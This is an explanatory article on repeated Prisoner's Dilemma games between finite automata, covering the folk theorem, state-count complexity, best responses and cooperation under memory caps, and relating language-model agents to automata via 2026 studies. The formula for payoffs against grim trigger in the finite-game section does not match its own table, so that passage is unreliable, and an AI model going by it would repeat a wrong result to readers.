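# What repeated games between finite automata teach about cooperation among AI agents

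## What is a repeated game between finite automata?

A repeated game between finite automata is a game theory model in which two players play the same game round after round, each through a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its move this round, and the other machine's move determines its next state. Each player chooses a machine once, before the first round, and receives whatever it earns against the other machine. Economists adopted the model in the 1980s to study players with limited memory, since a machine with more states can remember more of the past. The model suits software at least as well as people. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) point out in *Repeated games for multiagent systems* that artificial agents usually have limited memory and computing power, so any strategy they follow needs a finite description.

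### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row earns one point more by defecting. Row gets 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

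In a repeated game, the same two players play a single game, called the stage game, every round without end. A strategy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history of play. In *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1998) argues that the endless model fits when players expect, after each round, that another will follow, even if there is in fact a last round. It does not fit players who reason backwards from a known last round.

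To compare endless streams of payoffs, a player needs to turn each stream into a single number. One way is the long-run average payoff, the limit of the average per round as the number of rounds grows. It ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch: a player who earns 0 for a thousand rounds and 3 ever after has a long-run average of 3. The other way is discounting. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the stream v₁, v₂, v₃, … is worth

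(1 − δ)(v₁ + δv₂ + δ²v₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ keeps the result on the scale of the stage game, so that a payoff of 3 in every round is worth exactly 3. Burkov and Chaib-draa say δ can stand for either patience or the chance that the game continues after the current round. They find the second reading more natural for artificial agents, because a machine can always break down and it is doubtful that software has to value the future the way people do. Much of the work on automata uses the long-run average instead, which makes the arithmetic easier.

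### Why repetition can hold an agreement together

Suppose both players use grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. Against this rule, a player who always cooperates earns 3 per round, while a player who defects earns 4 once and at most 1 per round after that. The single 4 doesn't affect the long-run average, so defecting averages at most 1 and cooperating averages 3. With discount factor δ, defecting is worth at most 4(1 − δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ, which exceeds 3 only if δ is below 1/3. So unless the players are very impatient, a pair of grim triggers is a Nash equilibrium in which both cooperate every round.

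Robert Aumann (2005), in his Nobel lecture *War and Peace*, describes repetition as a substitute for a court. When a court can enforce contracts, two parties can sign one that commits both to cooperate. Without a court, the threat of future punishment can keep them cooperating, provided that both care enough about the future to be deterred.

At worst, that threat can hold a player to the punishment level, the lowest payoff the others can impose on a player who responds as well as possible. Row can get 4 if Column cooperates but at most 1 if Column defects, so Column's harshest option is to defect, and Row's punishment level is 1. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 in every round.

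The folk theorem gives the converse, that patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any feasible payoffs above their punishment levels. Payoffs are feasible if they are the averages of some mixture of the four outcomes. (The name "folk theorem" comes from the 1950s, when game theorists widely knew the result but nobody had published it.) *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) draws the resulting set for the payoffs above, a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). Mutual cooperation, at (3, 3), is only one of its points.

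An agreement can hold even when it favors one player. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. Row averages 3.5 and Column 1.5. Column still keeps to the agreement because breaking it would lower Column's average to 1. The general proof uses the same idea. The players cycle through an agreed sequence of actions that gives the desired average payoffs, and any player who departs from it receives the harshest available punishment forever.

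There is little reason to doubt that a player would carry out such a threat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is the best reply to an opponent who will defect forever. In other games, punishing can hurt the punisher as well, which makes the threat less believable. Aumann sketches a solution that he and Lloyd Shapley found in 1976 and that Rubinstein found independently. Players punish an offence only until it no longer benefits the offender, and they also punish anyone who fails to punish.

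A more lasting complaint is that the theorem predicts very little on its own, because it is compatible with full cooperation, permanent defection and many unequal bargains. Rubinstein adds that it describes the payoffs players can reach but reveals little about the strategies that produce them. One way to learn more about the strategies is to ask what it takes to carry them out.

### Strategies as machines

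So far, a strategy could depend on the entire history of play. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that even in a Prisoner's Dilemma of only a hundred rounds, the number of available strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

A finite automaton is a much more modest object. The kind that game theorists use, which computer scientists call a Moore machine, has four parts:

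- a finite set of states Q;
- an initial state q₀ in Q;
- an action function f, which attaches one action to each state;
- a transition function g, which takes the current state and the opponent's latest action and returns the next state.

In the first round, the automaton plays f(q₀). If the opponent plays b, the automaton moves to state g(q₀, b) and plays the action f assigns to that state in the next round, and so on. The automaton's size is the number of states in Q.

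A diagram of an automaton shows its states as circles and its transitions as arrows. Always-defect needs one circle, marked D, with both arrows (one for the opponent's C, one for the opponent's D) leading back to it. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It has two circles, marked C and D, and starts in C. From either circle, the arrow for the opponent's C leads to the C circle and the arrow for the opponent's D leads to the D circle. Grim trigger differs from tit-for-tat in only one arrow, the one for the opponent's C from the D circle, which leads back to D instead of to C.

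That one arrow greatly changes how long the machine retains a defection. Tit-for-tat forgives an earlier defection after a single round of cooperation, while grim trigger, with just two states, still defects in round one million because of a defection in round one. A strategy with bounded recall (one that depends only on both players' actions in the last *m* rounds) can behave the same way as grim trigger even with *m* = 1. It cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round, so its own latest defection makes it defect again.

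Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, gave a good reason to measure a strategy's complexity by its number of states. Without referring to automata, they counted how many different strategies a strategy can turn into as play unfolds. That count equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry the strategy out. For example, after any history, what remains of tit-for-tat is either tit-for-tat again or a version that opens with D. Tit-for-tat has two continuations, so it needs two states.

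By the same count, some strategies are beyond every finite automaton. Rubinstein's example is a player who ignores the opponent and plays C, D, then C, D, D, then C, D, D, D, with each run of defections one round longer than the last. A person could follow this rule easily, but an automaton would need infinitely many states, because the sequence of moves still to come is different after each C. Size therefore measures how many situations a machine has to keep distinct, which need not match what people find easy. Rubinstein himself calls the measure naive. It ignores, for instance, how complicated the transitions between states are.

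This is still a considerable simplification. With two states, there are 4 ways to assign actions and 16 ways to draw the arrows, so there are 64 machines with a fixed starting state, and many of them behave identically.

### When two machines meet

Once each player has picked an automaton, the automata play the game without any further decisions from the players. In an example from Rubinstein's 1998 chapter, a four-state machine plays a two-state machine.

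The larger machine, the punisher, starts in state *c* and cooperates there until the opponent defects. It then defects for three rounds, passing through states *d1*, *d2* and *d3*, and returns to *c* regardless of what the opponent did during those rounds. The smaller machine is a reversed tit-for-tat. It cooperates in the first round and then plays the opposite of the opponent's previous move. It has two states, *c* for cooperating and *d* for defecting.

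| Round | Punisher's state | Reverse tit-for-tat's state | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | c | d | C, D | 0, 4 |
| 3 | d1 | d | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | d2 | c | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 5 | d3 | c | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 6 | c | c | C, C | 3, 3 |

In round 6 both machines are back in the states they started from. Each machine's current state is its only memory of earlier rounds, so the same five rounds repeat forever. The punisher's long-run average payoff is (3 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 4)/5 = 2.4, and reverse tit-for-tat's is (3 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 1.6.

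Every pair of finite automata ends up in a cycle like this, as Neyman proves. The two current states determine the round's actions, and the states and actions together determine the next two states, so all future play depends on the current pair of states. If the machines have m₁ and m₂ states, there are only m₁m₂ possible pairs, so some pair must repeat by round m₁m₂ + 1. Play then repeats the rounds since that pair first appeared. The cycle can therefore be no longer than m₁m₂ rounds. In the example, this limit is 8 and the actual cycle has length 5.

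A cycle can start after round one. When grim trigger meets always-defect, the first round gives (C, D) and every later round gives (D, D), so one introductory round comes before a cycle of length one. The long-run average payoff is the mean over the cycle, because the introductory rounds don't affect it. This average always exists for finite automata, and we can compute it by running the machines until a pair of states recurs. With arbitrary strategies, the average may never settle to a limit.

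### Finding the best response

The punisher earned 2.4 against reverse tit-for-tat. Its owner can't find out whether another machine would have done better by trying them all, because there are infinitely many. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) describes a direct method, based on a lemma that Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein published in 1988.

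The opponent's automaton can be drawn as a directed graph whose nodes are its states. Two edges leave each node, one for each action the player could take there. Each edge leads to the opponent's next state and carries the payoff the player earns from that action. Playing against the automaton means following a path through this graph. A player with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle, and its long-run average payoff is the average payoff along that cycle. The player's task is therefore to find the cycle with the highest average payoff among those reachable from the opponent's initial state.

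For tit-for-tat the map has two towns and four roads:

| Opponent's state | Player's action | Payoff | Opponent's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | C | 3 | c |
| c | D | 4 | d |
| d | C | 0 | c |
| d | D | 1 | d |

Only three loops visit no state more than once. A player can stay at *c* by always cooperating, for an average payoff of 3. A player can alternate between the two states, defecting at *c* and cooperating at *d*, for an average of (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Or a player can stay at *d* by always defecting, for an average of 1. The first loop has the highest average.

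More elaborate routes cannot improve on that. For example, a player who repeats C, D, C against tit-for-tat collects 3, 4, 0, an average of 7/3. This is the weighted average of one turn around the one-round loop, which yields 3, and one turn around the two-round loop, which yields 2 per round. Every long route breaks up into simple loops in the same way, and a weighted average never exceeds the largest value in it. Cooperating forever is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat does this against a copy of itself, so two tit-for-tats form a Nash equilibrium, at least when additional states carry no penalty.

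The method also handles the other machines quickly. On grim trigger's map, staying at *c* is again worth 3, while staying at *d* is worth at most 1. The condition that the player can *reach* the loop matters here, because after one defection the loop worth 3 is still on the map but no road leads back to it. Against the four-state punisher, a player who defects and then sits out the punishment earns 4, 1, 1, 1, an average of 1.75, so cooperating for 3 is better. On reverse tit-for-tat's map, a road worth 4 leads from *c* straight back to *c*. Always-defect takes it in every round, so it earns 4 per round with one state, while the punisher, with four states, got 2.4 against the same opponent.

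A best response never needs more states than the opponent has. The player earns the highest average payoff available by taking the shortest path to the best reachable loop of the opponent's states and then repeating that loop. The path and the loop together pass through each of the opponent's states at most once before the loop closes. The player can therefore build a machine with one state for each of the opponent's states on this route, each with the right action attached, and that machine is no larger than the opponent's.

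Hernández and Solan explain the bound by noting that a player who faces a fixed automaton with *m* states has a Markov decision problem with *m* states. In such a problem, the best action depends only on the current state, so the response has to track only the current state of the opponent's machine. The argument also holds for discounted payoffs, where Rubinstein builds the response by copying the opponent's states one for one and assigning to each the action that is best in it.

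Surplus memory, then, doesn't help against a *known* automaton. A machine with a million states does no better against tit-for-tat than always-cooperate, which has one state. But extra states can help a player whose opponent draws an automaton at random before play begins and keeps the draw secret, because the player can use them to find out which automaton was drawn.

### Aumann's proposal and the two lines that followed

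The idea of using finite automata to separate simple strategies from complicated ones goes back to Aumann's 1981 survey of repeated games. According to a note on a later version, Aumann (1985), *Repeated Games*, the survey grew out of material for a workshop on 10 August 1978. Muhammad and Joseph say the motive was realism, since many standard strategies for repeated games need an infinite memory, which no physical device has. Aumann may not have been the first to think of using automata in economics. Rubinstein (1986), *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, mentions unpublished notes by Marschak and McGuire that suggest them as a model of bounded rationality.

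Replacing strategies with automata does not by itself change much, and the folk theorem still holds almost entirely. If a deal repeats every K rounds, each player can use a machine with K states for the agreed sequence, plus one state that punishes forever. Column's lopsided deal with Row, for example, takes three states on each side. The only payoffs lost are those that require mixing outcomes in irrational proportions, because a finite cycle can only produce rational ones. To get new results, theorists had to make memory scarce, which they did in two ways.

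In 1985, Abraham Neyman let each player use any automaton up to a given size. Players in his model don't care how many states they use within that limit, and the interesting questions concern what happens when the limits are large, small or unequal. Rubinstein's 1986 model sets no limit but assumes that players prefer fewer states. They care first about their average payoff and use the number of states only to choose between machines with the same payoff. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, notes that the two began independently and had different aims. Neyman wanted to explain cooperation in games with a last round, where the standard theory predicts none. Rubinstein wanted to know how complex a strategy players would choose if they placed some value on simplicity.

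The choice between capping the number of states and deducting from a player's payoff for each state matters most for threats. When two grim triggers meet, both cooperate forever and neither enters its D state. A player allowed two states loses nothing by keeping the unused one, but if each state lowers the payoff even slightly, the player would rather drop it.

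## In what sense is a language-model agent a finite automaton?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It does not come with a state diagram. To let the model play a repeated game, a program writes a prompt with the rules and recent moves, extracts a move from the model's answer, and updates the prompt for the next round. The model and this program together form an agent. In the simplest setup, the prompt is the agent's only record of earlier rounds, and the number of past rounds it includes is the agent's history window. Game theorists studied players with this kind of limited memory, called bounded recall, long before language models existed.

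### Two kinds of bounded recall

A player with bounded recall chooses each action based on the last *m* rounds. Neyman distinguishes two versions. In the first, which Aumann and Sylvain Sorin used, the player recalls only the opponents' actions. In the second, which Kalai and Stanford used, the player also recalls its own.

An agent that sees both players' moves can play grim trigger by recalling only the last round. If it sees only the opponent's moves, no window is long enough, because an opponent who defects once and then cooperates for *m* rounds leaves the same *m*-round window as one who never defected.

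Experiments with language models often use the second version. For example, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed agents all players' decisions from the previous 0 to 80 rounds, in games of up to 500 rounds.

Any strategy with bounded recall fits inside a finite automaton. Give the automaton one state for each possible content of the window, and attach to each state the action that the strategy picks after seeing that content. After every round, the automaton moves to the state whose window lacks the oldest round and includes the newest. If |A| is the number of action combinations in one round, there are |A|^*m* possible windows, so |A|^*m* states are enough. (In the first few rounds, when there is too little history to fill the window, Neyman fills it with an invented past, which serves as the initial state.)

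Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible action combinations, so a window of one round gives 4 states, a window of ten gives about a million, and a window of twenty gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The 80-round window in *The Memory Curse* gives about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

In *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017) treat these windows as nodes in a graph and look for the best cycle, much as one does for automata. They prove that in an infinitely repeated game, a player facing a strategy that remembers *k* rounds needs to remember at most *k* rounds to play a best response. Sometimes remembering fewer rounds is not enough.

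If the game has a fixed last round, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until that round and then defect. In a long game, an agent that sees only a fixed window of recent rounds can't tell when to switch, because the window before the last round looks exactly like the one a round earlier. Experimenters can supply the missing information in the prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) told its models the total number of rounds and the current round number, so they could base their choices on the round number as well as on recent moves.

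### A small machine that no window can copy

The reverse doesn't hold, because some very small automata can't be reproduced with a window of any length. One example is a machine that forgives two defections over the whole game and defects forever after the third. It has four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more defections by the opponent, and it cooperates in all but the last. Each of the first three defections moves it to the next state, and it never moves back.

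A strategy that depends only on the last *m* rounds cannot do the same, however large *m* is. Suppose one opponent cooperates from the start, while another defects in rounds 1 and 2 and then cooperates for *m* rounds. The machine cooperates throughout, so the last *m* rounds against each opponent show only mutual cooperation. If each opponent now defects once, the last *m* rounds are still identical, but the machine forgives the first opponent and punishes the second. A strategy that depends only on those rounds must respond to both opponents in the same way.

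Grim trigger avoids this problem because it retaliates at once and keeps defecting, so its own defections stay in the recent history. The forgiving machine's moves don't reflect the first two offences, so a language-model agent that sees only a history window can't follow its rule either. The agent could follow it if it were allowed to keep a running count in a note.

### The parts of an agent

The parts of an agent correspond to parts of an automaton roughly as follows.

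| Part of the agent | Counterpart in the automaton |
|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) and the program around it | The rules for choosing actions and changing states |
| The text in the context window when a round begins | The current state |
| The opponent's latest move | The input |
| Random sampling of tokens | Random actions |
| Notes the agent writes for itself | Additional states |
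| Files and databases outside the model | Additional states, possibly without limit |

The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, and the history window is usually a small part of it. A note that can hold any of *N* different texts multiplies the number of states by up to *N*. The forgiving machine needs only a note that holds a number from 0 to 3.

Sampling is a further departure from the automata of the 1980s. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore lead to cooperation in one run and defection in another. Neyman describes a mixed-action automaton, which suits this case because each state fixes the probability of each action rather than a single action.

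This differs from a mixed automaton, where a player picks a deterministic automaton at random before the game and then uses it throughout. Suppose a one-state machine chooses its move by tossing a fair coin every round. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a deterministic finite automaton must eventually repeat a cycle of moves, but the coin-tossing machine almost surely never will. So no random choice among deterministic finite automata, whatever their sizes, can reproduce this one-state machine's behavior.

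Even a little randomness can change the long-run result. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes cooperate forever and earn 3 each per round. If each plays the wrong action with some small probability, one mistaken defection starts a series of alternating retaliations, and a second mistake can turn it into mutual defection or restore cooperation. However small that probability is, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time in the long run, and the average payoff falls to (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.

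*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) gives the general rule for players who remember only the previous round. If they make no errors, play ends in a cycle, which can depend on how the game began. Errors make the sequence of outcomes a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities for the next one, and the long-run frequencies then no longer depend on how the game began.

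### A language model as a Markov chain

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved a similar result for the text itself. For a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens, the states are all token sequences of length 1 to *K*. There are T + T² + … + T^K of them, or roughly T^K. When the model generates a token, the Markov chain moves to the sequence with that token added at the end and, if the window was already full, the oldest token removed.

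A model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01, it can move to 010 or 011. Since 011 fills the window, generating a 0 drops the oldest token and leads to 110.

Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. It was trained on only about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

They also proved that the chain has a single stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that it approaches from any prompt. How fast it approaches them depends on the window and the temperature. A toy model with a three-token window took about 300 steps to reach the stationary distribution at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

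The finite number of states carries over to games, as long as the agent has no growing storage outside its context window. Two such agents playing each other form one larger finite chain. The stationary distribution is less useful, because it describes a model that reads only its own output. In a game, the opponent supplies part of the text and a program may rebuild the prompt every round. Even where long-run frequencies exist, a game of a few hundred rounds may end long before play approaches them.

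Finiteness alone is also a weak property, since even a laptop is a finite automaton. The theorems about automata become informative when they compare sizes, such as the two players' numbers of states, but we learn little from such a comparison when the number of states has more than 9,000 digits. So the practical question is how many of its states an agent actually uses.

### Nominal and effective states

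Kalai and Stanford count two histories as the same state if the agent would behave the same way after both, whatever the opponent did next. An agent with a 20-round window that always plays tit-for-tat has 1.1 trillion nominal states but only two effective ones. Neyman extends the count to mixed-action automata, where "the same way" means with the same probabilities.

An exact count of states is too strict for a language model, because almost any change in the prompt shifts the model's probabilities a little. If an agent cooperates with probability 0.91 after one history and 0.90 after another, the exact count treats these as two states. A useful count has to ignore small differences, and the number of states then depends on the largest difference it ignores.

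Researchers have begun to estimate such machines from transcripts, and one approach is to look for familiar strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on simulated play by four rules: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. Each rule needs at most two states. They then applied the best classifier to ten-round games between language models. However, the classifier's only possible outputs are these four rules, so it assigns one of them even to an agent that follows none.

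*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping team, suggests that this is a serious problem. The team first checked whether any of the four rules fitted a game exactly, and used a classifier only when that check didn't settle the label. They examined 20,000 records, each of one agent's ten moves in a game, from five commercial models. Most records matched no rule cleanly. Of the records labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% fitted no rule exactly.

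The models' play was often close to a simple rule. At the smallest and largest payoffs tested, each model deviated from the nearest rule in about 0.3 to 2.2 of the ten rounds on average. This is weaker evidence of rule-following than it seems, because any ten-round record differs from either always-cooperate or always-defect in at most five rounds. All five models also responded more strongly to their own previous move than to their partner's, whereas tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's.

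Han and colleagues also tested the effect of multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, which leaves a game strategically unchanged. The cooperation rate of Grok 4.20 nevertheless ranged from 27% to 91% across these rescalings. Any automaton fitted to such play therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt, and changing the payoff units in the prompt may produce a different automaton.

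*SODE* (2026) takes a looser approach, recording how often an agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, without using named strategies. These rates are a useful summary, but they alone cannot show that one round of memory is enough to describe an agent's behavior, because they can be calculated for any agent, including one that relies heavily on older rounds.

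The best evidence that short programs can describe how models play comes from longer games. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against scripted bots, then used an automated search to find short programs that predict a player's next move. The best programs predicted the models' moves at least as well as a neural network did, and much simpler programs came close to the best.

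The simple programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 each contain a table of 27 values for the player's own options and a second table that tracks the opponent's habits. The second table has 9 entries for Gemini and 27 for GPT 5.1, compared with 3 for human players. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about the models and do not claim to have found the models' inner workings. Because the tables hold running averages, each of which can take many values, a few dozen entries can still produce an enormous number of states.

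Outside games, researchers extract automata from the logs of agents at work. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort logged steps into categories, then applies the Alergia algorithm, which merges histories when the behavior that follows them looks statistically similar. Kalai and Stanford's count groups histories in much the same way, but only when the behavior that follows them is identical.

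*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) derives machines of only 7 to 43 states from twelve sets of agent logs. Its method makes one state for each type of action the agent can have just taken, plus an initial state, so the small numbers are partly a result of the method. On one set of customer-service logs, it produced 43 states, the Alergia algorithm produced 75, and a third algorithm still had 63,897 when it ran out of time. The small machines do capture some of the agents' behavior, because knowing an agent's last action removed 51–68% of the uncertainty about its next one. On one benchmark, a single machine could replay the logs of four different models without error. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the software and tasks around a model shape the machine more than the model does.

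In repeated games, all these methods are limited because a transcript shows only the states that play has reached. If two agents cooperate in every round, their transcript is the same whether they would have punished a defection forever, once or never. Scripted opponents that defect can reveal some of the other states. The 2026 comparison of providers and generations used thirteen scripts, two of which aren't finite automata in an endless game because they need a count that can grow without limit. One punishes with longer and longer runs of defection, and the other cooperates if the opponent has cooperated more than half the time.

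### Where the mapping fails

The theory assumes that each player chooses a machine once and keeps it. But a company can replace the model behind an agent partway through a long relationship, and the new model may play differently. According to the title of that same comparison, cooperation diverges across providers and generations. If developers train the new model on records of earlier games, events that left the context window long ago can also affect its play through its weights.

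Storage that can grow is a deeper problem. Agents in pricing experiments already carry notes from one round to the next. An agent that can add to its files indefinitely and run programs on them is closer to a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory, than to a finite automaton. Every finite automaton has a best response no larger than itself, but Chen and colleagues cite proofs that some Turing-machine strategies in endless games have best responses that no Turing machine can carry out. Real storage is finite, but the limit may be too large to affect play.

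The proof that two automata fall into a cycle also assumes that they keep playing each other. If an agent meets a new partner each round, its next input comes from a different machine, so we have to track the states of the whole population and who meets whom. What the agent remembers about one partner may be of little use with the next. *CoopEval* (2026) therefore examines how models respond to a co-player's previous action both under reputation and under ordinary repetition.

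Finally, some agents reason about their opponent's strategy. In the method from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), an agent guesses the opponent's strategy from the history in each round, then simulates how its own options would fare against it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looks for a similar representation of the opponent in the written reasoning of a model that plays thirty rounds against scripted strategies.

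A language-model agent with a limited context window is still a finite machine. But it reconsiders its strategy during the game, and if its opponent does too, each is trying to identify a strategy that changes in response to its own. An agent that can read its opponent's prompt or source code differs even more from the automata in these repeated-game models, which react only to the opponent's moves.

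## Which agreements can players with limited memory sustain, and does a known last round matter?

Suppose each player may use any automaton up to a maximum number of states, and using more states within that limit doesn't lower the player's payoff. In an endless Prisoner's Dilemma, the limit rules out only agreements whose repeating cycle of moves is too long. An agreement needs one state for each round of its cycle, plus one more, so a limit of 100 states allows cycles of up to 99 rounds. Cycles of that length can come within a few hundredths of a point of any payoffs in the folk-theorem set.

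Ben-Porath proved a similar result for all two-player games. If both caps grow without limit and the logarithm of the larger becomes negligible relative to the smaller, the set of equilibrium payoffs converges to the folk-theorem set. Caps of n and n⁵ meet this condition, but n and 2ⁿ don't.

As in the folk theorem, the players follow an agreed cycle and punish any departure from it. The condition on relative size is needed because, in some games, a punisher has to be unpredictable, and an opponent with exponentially more states could work out the punisher's pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest punishment is to defect forever. This takes one state and works against an opponent of any size, so the caps only have to grow.

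With three players, the theorem no longer answers the question, because two players may be able to coordinate against the third. In an example from Neyman, two players who randomize independently can limit the third player to 5 points, but they could limit that player to 4 if they both acted on the same secret coin toss. Automata have no shared coin, but the two can create a substitute if one of them has vastly more memory than the third player. One plays a long random sequence, the other records it, and both then base their moves on it. The third player observes the same sequence but has too few states to record it.

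### Backward induction

Now suppose the game lasts T rounds and both players know T. Both defect in round T, because no later round remains in which to punish a defection. Nothing they do in round T − 1 can change that, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round T − 2, and so on back to round 1. In a ten-round game, each player gets 10 points instead of the 30 that cooperating throughout would have earned them.

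This argument, called backward induction, assumes that players would choose sensibly after every possible history, including ones that never occur. A different argument shows that no Nash equilibrium can include cooperation. In the last round where either player cooperates, a player who cooperates could instead defect from then on. That player would gain a point in that round and lose nothing later, because both players were going to defect in the remaining rounds, earning 1 each, and a defector never gets less than 1.

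In experiments, people nevertheless achieve some cooperation. Neyman's explanation keeps the assumption that players maximize their payoffs and adds only the cap on size.

### Counting takes states

The best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate for T − 1 rounds and defect in the last. This earns one point more than cooperating throughout, but it requires an automaton with T states.

For example, suppose an automaton plays ten rounds against grim trigger and defects only in the last. Grim trigger cooperates as long as the other automaton does, so the other automaton receives the same input every time and can count rounds only by changing state. If it were in the same state in rounds 3 and 7, its moves from round 3 onward would match its moves from round 7 onward, so a defection in round 10 would imply one in round 6. The same reasoning applies to any two rounds, so all ten need different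 states.

By the same reasoning, an automaton that first defects in round *k* needs at least *k* states. The table shows what a player earns over ten rounds against grim trigger by defecting from round *k* to the end.

| First defection | Total payoff | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 1 |
| Round 10 | 31 | 10 |
| Round 9 | 29 | 9 |
| Round 8 | 27 | 8 |
| Round 1 | 13 | 1 |

In a game of T rounds, a player who first defects in round *k* against a grim trigger earns T + 2*k* + 1 in total. This exceeds the 3T from cooperating throughout only if *k* = T, so defecting before the last round lowers the player's total. If the cap is at least 2 states and at most T − 1, two grim triggers are therefore an equilibrium, and the players cooperate to the end. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the same range for two tit-for-tats. Constant defection is also still an equilibrium,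 so the cap makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Limiting one player's memory can be enough to sustain cooperation in most rounds, even with a known last round. Suppose that in a ten-round game Row may use eight states and Column may use ten. Row plays grim trigger. Column cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, but switches to permanent defection if Row defects first. Column earns 31 and Row earns 27. Row could earn 29 by defecting in round 9, but that takes nine states. With eight states, Row can delay its first defection only until round 8, which earns 27, the same as grim trigger. Neither player can gain by changing automaton, and they cooperate in nine of the ten rounds.

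If both caps are T or more, simple equilibria like these disappear. A player with T states can play any list of T moves by using one state per round. Against a known automaton, this is as good as having no cap. Two known automata can then form an equilibrium only if they would also form one without caps, which means that both defect throughout.

### Filling the opponent's memory

Players can sustain cooperation under much larger caps on their number of states if each draws an automaton at random before the game and the opponent doesn't know which one was drawn. Neyman showed this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). The players have to remember so much about the opening rounds that they have no states left for counting rounds.

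Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a version of this construction in 1994. *Rationality and Complexity* outlines it in four steps:

1. Each player draws a random string of *d* moves, called a business card, and plays it in the first *d* rounds.
2. In the next *d* rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the cards caused.
3. They cooperate for a fixed number of rounds.
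4. Each plays a string that combines both cards, for example C wherever the cards agree and D wherever they differ. They then return to step 3.

Any departure leads to permanent defection. In step 4, both players play the same string, so in each round they both earn 3 points or both earn 1. A player who has forgotten the opponent's card can't work out the string.

Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the cards have 10 moves, and each loop consists of 190 rounds of cooperation and 10 rounds of step 4. The average payoff per round of a loop is (190 × 3 + 10 × 2)/200 = 2.95. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cards. An automaton has to keep track of both the opponent's card and its position in the loop throughout, which takes 200 × 1,024 = 204,800 states. If the cap on states is only slightly higher, each player has about twenty times as many states as there are rounds, but this tracking uses nearly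 all of them.

A player could free some states by no longer using them to handle certain cards. To count to round 10,000 after one particular card, the player needs about 9,800 additional states, so it must stop handling 49 other cards at 200 states each. The player gains one point in the last round if the one card turns up, but if any of the 49 turns up, it fails step 4 in the first loop and loses almost 2 points per round for the rest of the game, about 19,000 points in all. Every card is equally likely, so on average the player loses far more than it gains.

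Larger caps require longer cards, but each additional move doubles the number of possible cards, so the card's length has to grow only with the logarithm of the cap. The cards take up a tiny part of a long game if the cap is around T¹⁰, but about half of it if the cap is around 2^(T/2). This is why the size of the cap relative to an exponential function of T matters.

### The exact conditions

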